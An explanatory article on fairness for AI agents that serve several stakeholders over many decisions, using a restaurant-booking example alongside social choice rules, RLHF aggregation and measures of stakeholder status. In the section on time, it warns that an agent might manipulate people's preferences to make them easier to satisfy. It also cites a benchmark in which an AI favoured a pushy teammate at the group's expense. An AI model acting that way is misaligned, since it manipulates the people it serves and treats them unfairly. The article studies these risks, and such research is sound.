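# Pluralistic alignment over time: treating an AI agent's stakeholders fairly across its lifetime

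## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act on human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment is the part that deals with systems serving people who want different things. Most research on it looks at one answer or decision at a time, while pluralistic alignment over time looks at how well a system treats each person it affects over a whole series of decisions.

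Suppose three friends regularly eat out together and let an AI assistant book the restaurant. Two prefer restaurants of type X and the third prefers type Y, so no booking suits all three. If the assistant always follows the majority, each booking is easy to defend, but after a year the friend who prefers Y has never had the kind of dinner they wanted. If it occasionally books Y, it disappoints two people to please one on those evenings, but the year as a whole looks much fairer.

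In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024), the University of Toronto computer scientists Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith proposed judging such an agent on the whole year. They used "temporal pluralism" to mean that a system reflects different stakeholders' values at different times. A stakeholder is a person or group whose interests the agent's decisions affect and ought to serve. The dinner example is theirs, with three friends on the poster for the paper and five in the paper itself. They credit the idea to Martin Lackner's 2020 work on perpetual voting, in which a group votes on one question after another.

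The proposal grew out of earlier work on fairness. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, ICML 2024) compares two ways of delivering 80,000 vaccines to countries A and B over four months. Under the first plan, A receives 20,000 in each of the first two months and B receives 20,000 in each of the last two. Under the second, both receive 10,000 every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 under either plan, but under the first, people in B spend two months without vaccines, and some may fall ill in that time. The unfairness is visible only to someone who checks the history of deliveries before the four months are over. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing COVID vaccines, also considered fairness over time. It aimed for countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past allocations as an input.

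Three of the four authors then applied the framework to alignment, and Klassen and colleagues presented the result as a poster at the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop of NeurIPS 2024, another large machine learning conference. The mathematics changed little. They kept the fairness paper's scoring scheme, which measures how each stakeholder has fared at chosen moments and combines the measurements into one number, and renamed that number a temporal pluralism score. The paper is a short position paper with no experiments. The limited evidence that a machine can learn to pursue such a score comes from the ICML paper's simulations, which concern handing out doughnuts and loans.

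### Decisions, histories and memory

Both papers use the vocabulary of the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. The agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state. The probability of each possible new state depends only on the current state and the action. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions so far, and a *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action.

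The ordinary model has a single reward function, which attaches a number to each step. Alamdari and colleagues gave every stakeholder their own: Rᵢ(s, a, s′) is the reward that stakeholder i receives when action a leads from state s to state s′. Adding up i's rewards along the trajectory gives i's return,

Gᵢ = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward from the first step and the discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. For the three friends, the state might be the date and the list of restaurants with a free table, an action is a booking, and each friend's reward is 1 for a dinner of their preferred type and 0 otherwise.

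Something is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state, and *non-Markovian* if it also depends on the history that led to that state. With one stakeholder, the distinction hardly matters, because in the standard case of a process that runs forever, some Markovian policy always achieves the highest expected return, so the agent doesn't need memory.

With three friends it does matter. Suppose they dine every Friday, both types of restaurant always have tables, and the date makes no difference. Every Friday is then the same state, so a Markovian policy has to treat them all alike. It can always choose X, always choose Y, or use a lottery with the same odds each week. It cannot choose Y on the grounds that the last two dinners were at X. To do that, the agent needs either a policy that uses the history or a state that includes a summary of it, such as a running count of dinners of each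 type. Computer scientists call the second approach memory augmentation.

### Sum, minimum and product

Deciding which sequence of dinners is best for the group requires combining several people's results into one number. A function that does this is called a social welfare function, and Alamdari and colleagues list three well-known ones. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of everyone's utilities. Rawlsian welfare, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the utility of the worst-off person. Nash welfare is the product of all the utilities, so it is zero if anyone's utility is zero.

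Take twelve dinners, and let each friend's utility be the number of dinners at their preferred type.

| Dinners at Y | Utilities (X, X, Y) | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 12, 0 | **24** | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8, 8, 4 | 20 | 4 | **256** |
| 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | **6** | 216 |

Each function favours a different split of the year's dinners. The sum is highest with no dinners at Y, since each dinner moved from X to Y suits one friend instead of two. The minimum is highest at an even split. With y dinners at Y, the product is (12 − y)² × y, which peaks at y = 4, so the friend who makes up a third of the group gets a third of the dinners. The arithmetic doesn't determine which split is fair, and Alamdari and colleagues call the definition of fairness a design choice with normative and political implications.

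For a single dinner, booking X gives the three friends utilities of 1, 1 and 0, and booking Y gives them 0, 0 and 1. The minimum and the product are zero for both bookings. Only the sum differs, and it is always higher for X. The two functions that protect the worst-off friend therefore cannot guide the choice on a single evening unless the assistant also counts earlier evenings. This is a large part of the appeal of scoring whole trajectories.

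### Other kinds of pluralism

The Toronto group took its notion of pluralism from *Position* by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), who objected that the usual training methods fit AI models to an average human preference and treat disagreement between people as noise. In their tests on survey and personality questions, alignment training moved nearly every model further from the distribution of human answers. They defined three ways for a model to be pluralistic. The definitions were written for language models, but they expected them to apply to the actions of agents too.

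**Overton pluralism.** A model is Overton-pluralistic if it responds to a query with all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views a public finds acceptable at a given time. If asked where the three friends should eat, such a model would describe both types of restaurant. That is fine for advice, but a booking assistant has to book one table. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition requires responses long enough to include several answers. Since a single action can't include them all, a temporally pluralistic agent reflects each view somewhere in a series of actions.

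**Steerable pluralism** means that a model faithfully reflects whichever perspective its user specifies. If told to choose as a lover of Y would, the model books Y. This doesn't settle whose perspective should govern tonight's dinner, which is the question temporal pluralism is about. The two could be combined, with something else deciding whose turn it is and the steerable model choosing as that friend would.

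**Distributional pluralism.** A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give a certain response as the population it represents. For the friends, it would book Y with probability one third. Klassen and colleagues see this as closely related to the simplest version of their own idea, in which each stakeholder gets their way a fair fraction of the time. They reason that over many queries, a subgroup making up n percent of the population can expect n percent of the responses to suit it.

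However, a lottery is fair only on average. If the assistant draws lots independently each week, the friend who likes Y has about a 20 percent chance of getting nothing in any four consecutive dinners, and twelve dinners include exactly the expected four at Y only about 24 percent of the time. An assistant that keeps count can avoid such runs. Klassen and colleagues give further reasons for wanting more structure than a lottery. Some periods may matter more than others. One action can limit what is possible later, so the agent may have to plan ahead to satisfy someone next month. People may also care about the order of events, which independent draws cannot control.

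### Three roles of time

Time bears on alignment with a group in several ways, and Klassen and colleagues distinguish three.

People's preferences change, so an answer that covered the range of reasonable views five years ago may miss part of it today. An AI system can itself cause such changes. Klassen and colleagues warn that an agent that scores well by satisfying everyone might gain by making people more alike, because less diverse preferences are easier to satisfy. The booking assistant, for example, could persuade the third friend to like X. Other researchers have since worked on keeping up with changing preferences. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a jury of reward models (programs that predict which outputs people would prefer) ranks the AI's candidate decisions, and a voting rule selects the winner. The developers periodically update the jury by asking new participants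 a small subset of the original questions.

People also have preferences about the order of events. One diner wants dessert after the main course and another wants it first. A reward attached to single steps cannot express this preference unless the state records what the diner has already eaten, but a reward on the whole trajectory can. A reward machine is one way to write such a reward. It is a small diagram of stages that the agent moves through as events occur. The paper's example gives a reward of 1 only to trajectories where dessert follows the main course.

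Finally, an agent may be able to satisfy different people only at different times. This is the paper's main subject, which it calls "temporal pluralism". Economists have asked a related question about how to weigh the welfare of generations who live at different times. The problem doesn't depend on people's values changing, since the three friends face it even if their tastes stay fixed for life. This is easy to miss, and *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), for instance, cites the proposal as one about stakeholders whose values shift.

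### Why shared agents matter now

In 2024 an AI agent that took instructions from a whole group was mostly hypothetical. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which puts its Claude model into channels of the workplace chat service Slack. Anyone in a channel can give it tasks, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) says it remembers relevant information from the channels it is in. That memory could provide data for a record of whose requests it has favoured. Fortune (2026) reported that all members of a company can work with a single Claude "identity". Ethan Mollick, whose team used the product, wrote in One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap* that in practice it takes orders from everyone, with confusing results. He also described a benchmark in which an AI often gave a pushy teammate what they wanted at the team's expense.

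Part of the problem comes from training. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that the usual training data assign every instruction to the same "user" role, so models learn no explicit way to represent several people with separate claims. They tested 26 models and found that leading ones often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' objectives conflicted. In their formal model, the agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum of user utilities. This is *per-decision aggregation*, which combines preferences afresh each time and keeps no record of earlier decisions. If the three friends have equal weights, the agent books X every time. The tests themselves check whether models follow rules that the researchers supply, such as a CEO's instruction outranking an engineer's. Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of weighing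 people's preferences to future work.

One might avoid the problem by giving each person their own agent and letting the agents negotiate. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested that arrangement with five frontier models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. Researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens (the units in which providers meter the use of a language model), developers shared a queue for merging code before a release, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups shared a food order or a trip booking. Either one agent, the coordinator, handled everyone's requests, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could communicate. Group outcomes were worse with separate agents in all four settings. For the two Claude models, the averages in three of them were:

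| Setting and measure | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one per user | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget, share of best achievable value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue, share of best achievable value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The teams failed for different reasons in different settings. With the token budget, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66 to 10 percent as teams grew from four to sixteen agents.

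The gap is not inevitable. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic's agents firmer instructions about booking, the Opus 5 team reached 95 percent and overtook its coordinator. A team lead with instructions to rank jobs by value had the same effect when four or eight users shared a token budget. But somebody has to write the instructions or appoint the lead, and the researchers caution that shared workspaces may have neither such instructions nor a lead. For now, the results are a fair reason to prefer one agent for everyone where that is an option.

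That choice leaves one agent to resolve every conflict between users, and the experiments do not test how such an agent should treat people over the long run. For the token budget, Paliskara and colleagues scored the total value of work completed in a single night, in scenarios they had designed to make fairness conflict with completing high-value jobs. A coordinator that ranks jobs by value every night could score very well for a year while one researcher, whose jobs never rank near the top, gets nothing done.

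## Deciding whether to balance at each decision or over time

An agent can avoid the worst outcomes for a minority without keeping a record of the past. Some rules that ignore history still give the third friend a fair number of dinners on average, and an agent that follows them is simpler to build and explain than one with a memory. Anyone building a shared agent should know how much fairness such rules can achieve. They should also check whether a later gain can make up for an earlier loss, since this isn't always possible.

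### Six dinners without a record

Suppose the three friends eat out six times. If the assistant holds a majority vote before each booking, X wins every vote and the third friend never gets their choice.

A lottery weighted by group size picks Y with probability one third. The third friend gets 2 dinners at Y on average, but has a (2/3)⁶ chance, about 9 percent, of getting none. The majority can also be unlucky, with about a 10 percent chance that four or more of the six dinners are at Y.

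A rota that repeats X, X, Y gives the third friend exactly 2.

| Rule | Average dinners at Y | Chance of none | Chance of exactly two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote each time | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Weighted lottery | 2 | 9% | 33% |
| Rota X, X, Y | 2 | 0% | 100% |

The rota needs a calendar but no record of who got what, so it can't make up for missed turns. If the Y restaurant is closed on the third Friday, the assistant books X, and the third friend ends up with 1 dinner of 6.

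The lottery works better when there are more decisions. Over 60 dinners, the third friend can expect to win 20, and about 95 percent of the time the number will fall between 13 and 27. A lottery may be good enough for a system that makes thousands of small choices, but it is risky for six dinners.

### Social choice in AI training

Social choice theory studies how to combine individuals' preferences into a collective decision. Alignment research has so far mostly applied it statically, with one vote or calculation per decision.

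Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare an AI model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the AI learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. When people disagree, this procedure merges their views in a way that nobody chose. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should choose the method deliberately, and suggested several points at which to apply it. A jury could rank each set of outputs, with a voting rule merging the rankings before the reward model learns from them. A model could instead predict how each member of a representative sample would rate an output, and a welfare function could combine the predictions. Or the system could skip this training and hold a simulated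 vote on its candidate responses each time someone makes a request.

The simulated vote is the closest match to a booking assistant, and it shows the limits of the static approach because the assistant would hold a new election every Friday and X would win each one. With more than two options, the result also depends on the voting rule. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options, and three well-known rules each pick a different winner from the same ballots.

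A developer who doesn't choose a rule for combining people's preferences still gets one from the training method. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, RLHF ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the response to a randomly chosen alternative. This amounts to a majority vote when there are two options, and with more it favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. It mixes several responses when majority preferences run in a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), but if one response beats all the others, the policy always chooses it, so the third friend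 would still get nothing.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* how abrupt this is. If 51 percent of people prefer one of two responses, both methods in their pure form always produce it. If two people in a hundred change their minds, they always produce the other one. Kim and colleagues wanted each group's favourite to appear in proportion to the group's size, but comparisons between pairs of options don't fully determine the groups' sizes. They do set an upper limit, because the people who rank an option first can't outnumber those who prefer it in its worst head-to-head contest. The method gives each option a probability proportional to this limit. For the three friends, the limits are 2/3 for X and 1/3 for Y, so the result is the weighted lottery.

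Kim and colleagues tested their proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and Nash learning both gave at least one group's favourite film no chance of selection. The proportional method gave every favourite at least 49 percent of its fair share on average, but people preferred its picks to a random film only 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for RLHF. A setting in the method lets developers trade proportionality against how often people prefer its picks. Kim and colleagues also proved that no rule can always select an option that beats all others and also guarantee every group some share.

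*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) widens the range of decisions open to a vote by applying social choice to each stage of AI development, from deciding whether to build a system to choosing data, labels and training objectives. Martin Lackner, whose work on perpetual voting inspired the restaurant example, is a co-author, but the framework treats each stage as a separate problem.

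### Choosing once for the whole sequence

*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) calls fairness that considers only the current step "myopic" and describes a clear consensus that meaningful fairness over a sequence requires memory. Two lines of work suggest that this requirement is a little too strong. In both, the group considers the whole sequence and makes one choice in advance, which the agent then follows without keeping records.

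*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) lets stakeholders vote on entire policies. Each stakeholder ranks policies by their own expected return over an unlimited future. Voting uses only these rankings, so the result doesn't depend on the units of reward. Adding up the rewards would be simpler, but doubling all of one person's rewards could then change the chosen policy even though that person's ranking stays the same.

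There are far too many policies to list on a ballot, so the researchers describe each one by how often it takes each action in each state. These frequencies make each policy a point, and all possible policies together fill a geometric shape. A stakeholder's rating of a policy is the fraction of the shape's volume made up of policies they like less. If they prefer a policy to 60 percent of the volume, they rate it 0.6.

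For the three friends, with the same choice every Friday, a policy is a single number p, the probability of booking Y. The third friend rates it p and the other two rate it 1 − p. Three of the rules in the paper then give three different answers:

| Rule | What it selects | p | Average dinners at Y of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | The highest total rating | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional veto | A policy that survives when any share of the people can veto the same share of policies | 1/3 | 2 |
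| Max-quantile | The highest possible lowest rating | 1/2 | 3 |

So voting on whole policies doesn't protect a minority by itself. Borda still favors the majority, while max-quantile doesn't account for two people wanting X and only one wanting Y.

The main guarantee for the max-quantile rule comes from Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, who proved that some policy always gets a rating of at least 1/e, about 37 percent, from everyone, however many people there are. They also proved that no higher figure holds in general, using a case where each person wants a different action in a single unchanging state. In that case, the best achievable lowest rating is 1/2 with two people and 4/9 with three, and it falls towards 1/e as the number grows. A person's rating can be much higher than their share of good outcomes. With 100 people in this example, a rating of 37 percent corresponds to getting one's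 preferred action 1 percent of the time.

They tested the rules in a simulation with five warehouses. An inspector can visit one warehouse per step, and any warehouse not visited may go from normal to risky and then have an incident. In one version, each of five people cares about a different warehouse. The table shows the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone fares equally well, and Nash welfare, calculated here as a geometric mean.

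| Rule | Gini index | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Highest minimum reward | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 |

With ten people who each cared about a random set of warehouses, max-quantile was again the most equal, with a Gini index of 0.06 against 0.10 for Borda and 0.20 for the sum. But the researchers gave people penalties on very different scales, then rescaled everyone's results before comparing them. The experiment therefore shows the danger of adding up numbers that aren't comparable, and is weaker evidence about sums and minimums when the units match.

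The policies in this simulation have no memory, but the current state shows some of the past, because a warehouse in the risky state is one that the inspector has not visited recently. Restaurant choices provide no such information when every Friday looks the same, so the chosen policy is a lottery and can't make up for a run of bad luck.

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer et al., 2026) studies systems that repeatedly rank batches of items, such as possible recipients of donated food. An item's score is a weighted sum of its numerical features. Each person has their own weights, but the group must agree on one set for all future batches.

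The usual approach is to average everyone's weights. Suppose two thirds of the people want exactly the opposite of what the other third want. The average then points the same way as the majority's weights, so the system ranks every pair of items as the majority would.

Baharav and colleagues use the *angular mean* instead. They treat each set of weights as a direction and choose the one with the smallest total squared angle to everyone's, counting larger groups for more. In the example, the two groups' directions are 180 degrees apart, and the angular mean lies 60 degrees from the majority's and 120 from the minority's. If the items' features vary evenly in all directions, two sets of weights at an angle of φ degrees agree on a fraction 1 − φ/180 of pairs. The majority therefore agrees with two thirds of the rankings and the minority with one third. Baharav and colleagues proved that, under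 the same assumption about features, any group that makes up a share α of the population agrees with at least a share α of the pairwise rankings in the long run.

In the example, a fixed rule can do this by giving weight to a feature that neither group cares about. If the groups disagree only about spicy food, the rule might also rank restaurants by their distance from the station, which then acts much like a lottery. This works only if the available restaurants vary. With the same two every week, fixed weights rank them the same way each time, and one group gets 0 of 6.

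The guarantee also applies only on average. No fixed rule of this kind can ensure proportional treatment within each batch, although the shortfall shrinks as batches get larger.

In tests on data about moral dilemmas, kidney allocation and food donations, people's weights were similar enough that all the methods did about equally well. The researchers then kept only the two features that produced the most varied disagreement. In the table, 1 means that the worst-treated person agrees with exactly their proportional share of the rankings.

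| Data (two features) | People | Average weights | Angular mean | Borda | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donations | 19 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Kidney allocation | 404 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 11 | 76 |
| Moral dilemmas | 137 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 30 |

The angular mean always passes, while average weights fail twice. But one person's proportional share is tiny in a group of 404. A score of 3.3 means the worst-treated person agreed with less than 1 percent of the rankings, whereas a random ranking would match anyone's on half of all pairs. The guarantee therefore protects a large minority more than an isolated individual.

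Proportional Sequential Borda does far better, with about 19 percent for the worst-treated person in the kidney data. It fills a ranking from the top, and after each pick it reduces the weight of the people who contributed most to that pick. In effect, it keeps a record within each batch, much as voting rules with memory do from one decision to the next.

An agent without memory can achieve balance on average if it makes many decisions or faces varied situations, but it can't notice that a stakeholder has done badly so far and make up for it.

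### When a later gain can make up for an earlier loss

Balancing over time makes sense when decisions repeat, the stakes are similar each time, and a later gain compensates for an earlier loss. Restaurant bookings usually meet these conditions. But one of the six dinners might be the third friend's birthday, and a simple count would treat it like any other dinner.

The gain also has to reach the person who suffered the loss. In the vaccine example, country B eventually receives as many doses as country A, but that doesn't help people in B who fell ill while waiting. The larger and more changeable a group is, the less we can tell from its total how its members fared. The same problem arises when people leave. If the third friend moves away after two dinners, a rota of X, X, Y has given them nothing.

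Some decisions happen only once, so the losing side can't expect to win the next round. One example is whether to build an AI system for a given purpose, which is the first stage in the framework of Bachmann and colleagues. Irreversible decisions are harder still, because they can make it impossible to compensate anyone later. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) combines citizens' utilities at each step and adds a safeguard against destructive actions, meaning those that might lead to a state where even the best policy is unsatisfactory. An agent that balances over time needs a similar check, because it relies on being able to compensate people later.

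An agent also should not trade away rights. If one friend has a severe nut allergy, two safe dinners don't make up for a dangerous one. The assistant should remove unsafe restaurants from the list before balancing the friends' preferences. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that pluralistic systems still need explicit safety and rights-based limits on which perspectives they act on.

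Balancing is unnecessary if one option suits everyone each time, but *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that the overlap between people's preferences shrinks rapidly as their number grows. If each person likes half of a town's restaurants, independently of the others, three friends will on average all like one restaurant in eight, and ten friends only about one in a thousand. Sometimes the group can split up instead. Conitzer and colleagues use the example of diners who go to different restaurants, and suggest that separate AI systems could serve people with very different values. Splitting up doesn't work for friends who want to eat together or a government that needs one policy.

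### Taking turns or always compromising

When friends take turns choosing a restaurant, each choice leaves someone with a dinner they didn't want. A critic could reasonably ask why the friends should impose on each other when they could pick a restaurant everyone finds tolerable.

In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but Nash welfare is higher for the first. If the choice comes up repeatedly and the two halves take turns at getting 3, everyone averages 2 either way. The case for compromise is then much weaker and depends on how good the compromise is and how bad the bad turns are.

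Suppose each of the three friends values their preferred type of restaurant at 1 and the other type at 0, and all three value restaurant Z equally. Over six dinners, the rota gives them totals of 4, 4 and 2.

| Value of Z to each friend | Total each from six dinners at Z | Compared with the rota |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.2 | Better for all three |
| 0.5 | 3 | Better for the third friend, worse for the other two |
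| 0.3 | 1.8 | Worse for all three |

The critic's objection is a good one against a fixed rota, but balancing over time doesn't require taking turns. An agent that scores whole trajectories can book the compromise, Z, every week if that scores best. Using the product of the totals, the rota scores 32. Six dinners at Z score 74 if Z is worth 0.7, so the agent would choose Z. If Z is worth 0.5, they score 27, and the agent would choose the rota. Compromise also has a drawback, because a rule that rewards broad acceptability tends to favour bland options.

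The critic still has a point about how to count a bad evening. If a dinner at the wrong type of restaurant is worth −1 instead of 0, the rota's totals become 2, 2 and −2. Then even a mediocre Z, worth 0.3, looks attractive, because the third friend gains 3.8 and the others lose only 0.2 each. A builder needs to know how strongly people feel as well as which option they prefer. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish a population that hardly cares from one split between strong opposing views, but that two are enough under mild assumptions.

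### Turn-taking and queuing

Klassen and colleagues suggest that turn-taking and queuing, which people already use to share things over time, could help in designing a temporal pluralism scheme. They don't develop the idea, but both practices have features worth copying.

Turn-taking doesn't require measuring how much anyone enjoyed their dinner. Anyone can check that it is working, and everyone knows the longest they will have to wait. The designer does have to decide whether to give turns to friends or to types of restaurant. The third friend gets 2 of 6 dinners if turns go to friends, and 3 if they go to types. If two more people who love X join the group, the third friend's share falls to a fifth with turns for friends but stays at a half with turns for types.

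Its main drawback is rigidity. The third friend's turn may come on an evening when they don't much care where they eat, although letting people swap turns would help. The turn missed because the restaurant was closed is also easy to fix, by letting the third friend keep the turn until they have had their dinner. This requires the assistant to have a memory, but only of whose turn it is.

Queues suit requests that arrive irregularly, such as the code merges and clinic appointments in the tests by Paliskara and colleagues. The queue itself records which requests are unmet. As long as requests don't arrive faster than the agent can handle them, serving them in the order they arrive eventually reaches everyone, including the researcher whose jobs never rank near the top.

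In a plain queue, urgent requests wait their turn like any others, which would be unacceptable in a clinic. Operating systems face a similar problem when scheduling tasks, and one common solution is to raise a task's priority the longer it waits. Urgent tasks still go first, but minor ones don't wait forever. People who ask for a lot also get an advantage from a queue, since ten requests take up ten places. Limiting each person to one place at a time prevents this, and the queue then works like turn-taking among whoever is currently waiting.

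## Measuring how well each stakeholder has been treated

An agent that makes up for past losses needs a number for how well each stakeholder has fared over the past year, and so does anyone who checks its work. A queue shows only who is still waiting.

Alamdari and colleagues call the rule that produces these numbers the *stakeholder status function*, U:

U : (S × A)* × S → ℝⁿ

S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and the asterisk means "any number of", so the input is a trajectory. The output is a list of n numbers, one per stakeholder, where U(τ)ᵢ measures how good the trajectory τ has been for stakeholder i. After twelve dinners, four of them at Y, U might return (8, 8, 4) for the three friends. U accepts trajectories of any length, so the assistant can update the numbers after every dinner.

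The definition doesn't specify what the numbers measure, so the builder has to choose, and that choice can largely determine what counts as fair.

### Counting decisions

The simplest status is the number of decisions that went a person's way, which anyone can check against a calendar. Klassen and colleagues use it in their restaurant example. Researchers on voting over time call it a voter's *satisfaction*. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) sets out two related measures that take account of group size.

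*Influence* splits the credit for each decision equally among the people who approve of it. A person's *quota* is a target to compare their satisfaction with. It is the sum of their support over all rounds, where their support in a round is the share of the group that approves of the most popular option they approve of. The friend who likes Y has support of 1/3 every Friday, so their quota after twelve dinners is 4.

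| Measure, with 4 of 12 dinners at Y | Each friend who likes X | Friend who likes Y | Dinners at Y that would make all three equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Influence | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Count minus quota | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A builder who aims for equality is deciding, perhaps without noticing, that the friend who likes Y should get half the dinners if they measure by the plain count, or a third if they measure by influence.

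Counts also ignore order. Four dinners at Y give the same count whether they come every third week or all at the end, although in the second case the friend first sits through eight dinners at X. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) covers a measure that distinguishes these cases, the *dry spell*, which is the number of times in a row a person is dissatisfied. The same paper mentions a requirement from Lackner's work that rounds with an option satisfying everyone should not affect the other rounds. A count can break this rule. Twelve more dinners that all three friends like would turn 8, 8 and 4 into 20, 20 and 16, which is much closer to equal as a ratio even though the assistant hasn't corrected the original imbalance.

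### Adding up rewards

A status can instead be the sum of a person's rewards, which accounts for some dinners being better than others. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the agent's best action can depend on these sums when a score gives more weight to whoever is worse off.

Discounting needs care here. The standard kind makes sense for planning ahead, but as a record of past treatment it is odd, because the oldest dinner counts most. *Past discounting*, which *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* proposes, works the other way round: the agent shrinks the old total by a fixed factor before adding the latest reward. With a factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 per dinner at Y, the third friend's status after twelve dinners is:

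| Method | Y at the first four dinners | Y at the last four dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Plain total | 4 | 4 |
| Standard discounting | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Past discounting | 1.5 | 3.4 |

A variant divides by the number of past rounds, shrunk in the same way, to give an average. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (2024) also has a discounted version that gives more weight to recent events.

The drawback is that old losses eventually stop counting. With a factor of 0.9 and weekly dinners, a dinner from a year ago has less than half a percent of its original weight. That hardly matters for restaurants, but it would matter to someone who lost one very important decision. Another approach is to use a fixed window. In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), the history behind a fairness measure can cover any period. For a hiring agent, that history consists of the applicants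 the agent has met and its decisions about them.

### Envy and distance from the average

Alamdari and colleagues also suggest basing status on envy. In the usual sense, A envies C if A would rather have C's share, judged by A's own tastes. If A has 6 doughnuts, C has 10 and A likes them all equally, A's envy amounts to 4 doughnuts. If A's are chocolate and A dislikes C's plain ones, A doesn't envy C. An advantage of this measure is that nobody has to compare A's enjoyment with C's. But envy only makes sense when people receive separate shares, so the measure doesn't work for friends who eat at the same restaurant.

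A person's distance from the group average works for both kinds of decision. Alamdari and colleagues define the unfairness of a trajectory to stakeholder i at time t as

unfairnessᵢ(τ, t) = U(τₜ)ᵢ − mean(U(τₜ))

where τₜ is the trajectory up to time t. Despite the name, a negative value means that the person is worse off than average. In their example, three children share 24 doughnuts. If A, B and C get 6, 8 and 10, the mean is 8 and the values are −2, 0 and +2, so the split is unfair to A in favour of C.

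The *overall* unfairness to a person is the sum of these values over every time step. To see what this adds, let the doughnuts arrive in two batches of twelve and treat each batch as one step:

| Batches (A, B, C) | Final counts | Unfairness after batch 1 | Unfairness after batch 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, then 3, 4, 5 | 6, 8, 10 | −1, 0, +1 | −2, 0, +2 | −3, 0, +3 |
| 3, 4, 5, then 5, 4, 3 | 8, 8, 8 | −1, 0, +1 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, +1 |

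In the second row the children end up equal, but A still has −1 for having been behind. Because the counts are running totals, a shortfall counts again at every step until the agent makes it up, so a longer delay lowers the child's overall value more. If the agent hands out doughnuts one at a time, giving eight to A, then eight to B, then eight to C, the overall values are +64, 0 and −64, although everyone ends up with eight.

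The measure captures only inequality. If the agent throws away all 24 doughnuts, everyone's unfairness is zero, so a builder also needs a measure of how well people do in absolute terms.

### Preferences about the order of events

These examples all attach a reward to a single step. Klassen and colleagues note that the framework works just as well with rewards that depend on the history, such as those of the diner who wants dessert after the main course. This diner's reward machine shows that the agent has to keep very little of that history.

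As Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it, a reward machine has a finite number of stages. At each step, a labelling function reports which relevant events have just happened. These events determine the machine's next stage and the reward it pays. The diner's preference needs three stages:

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no main course yet | Diner eats the main course | 1 | 0 |
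| 0: no main course yet | Anything else | 0 | 0 |
| 1: main course eaten | Diner eats dessert | 2 | 1 |
| 1: main course eaten | Anything else | 1 | 0 |
| 2: finished | None | | |

If the main course comes first, the machine moves to stage 1, and dessert then moves it to stage 2 for a reward of 1. If dessert comes first, the machine stays at stage 0. The main course then moves it to stage 1, and the meal ends there with no reward. The agent only has to remember the current stage.

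This machine would still reward a diner who had dessert, then a main course, then a second dessert. A stricter version could end the meal without reward as soon as the diner ate dessert before a main course. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a similar rule for an office robot, which earns a reward of 1 for fetching and delivering coffee but gets nothing if it breaks a decoration on the way.

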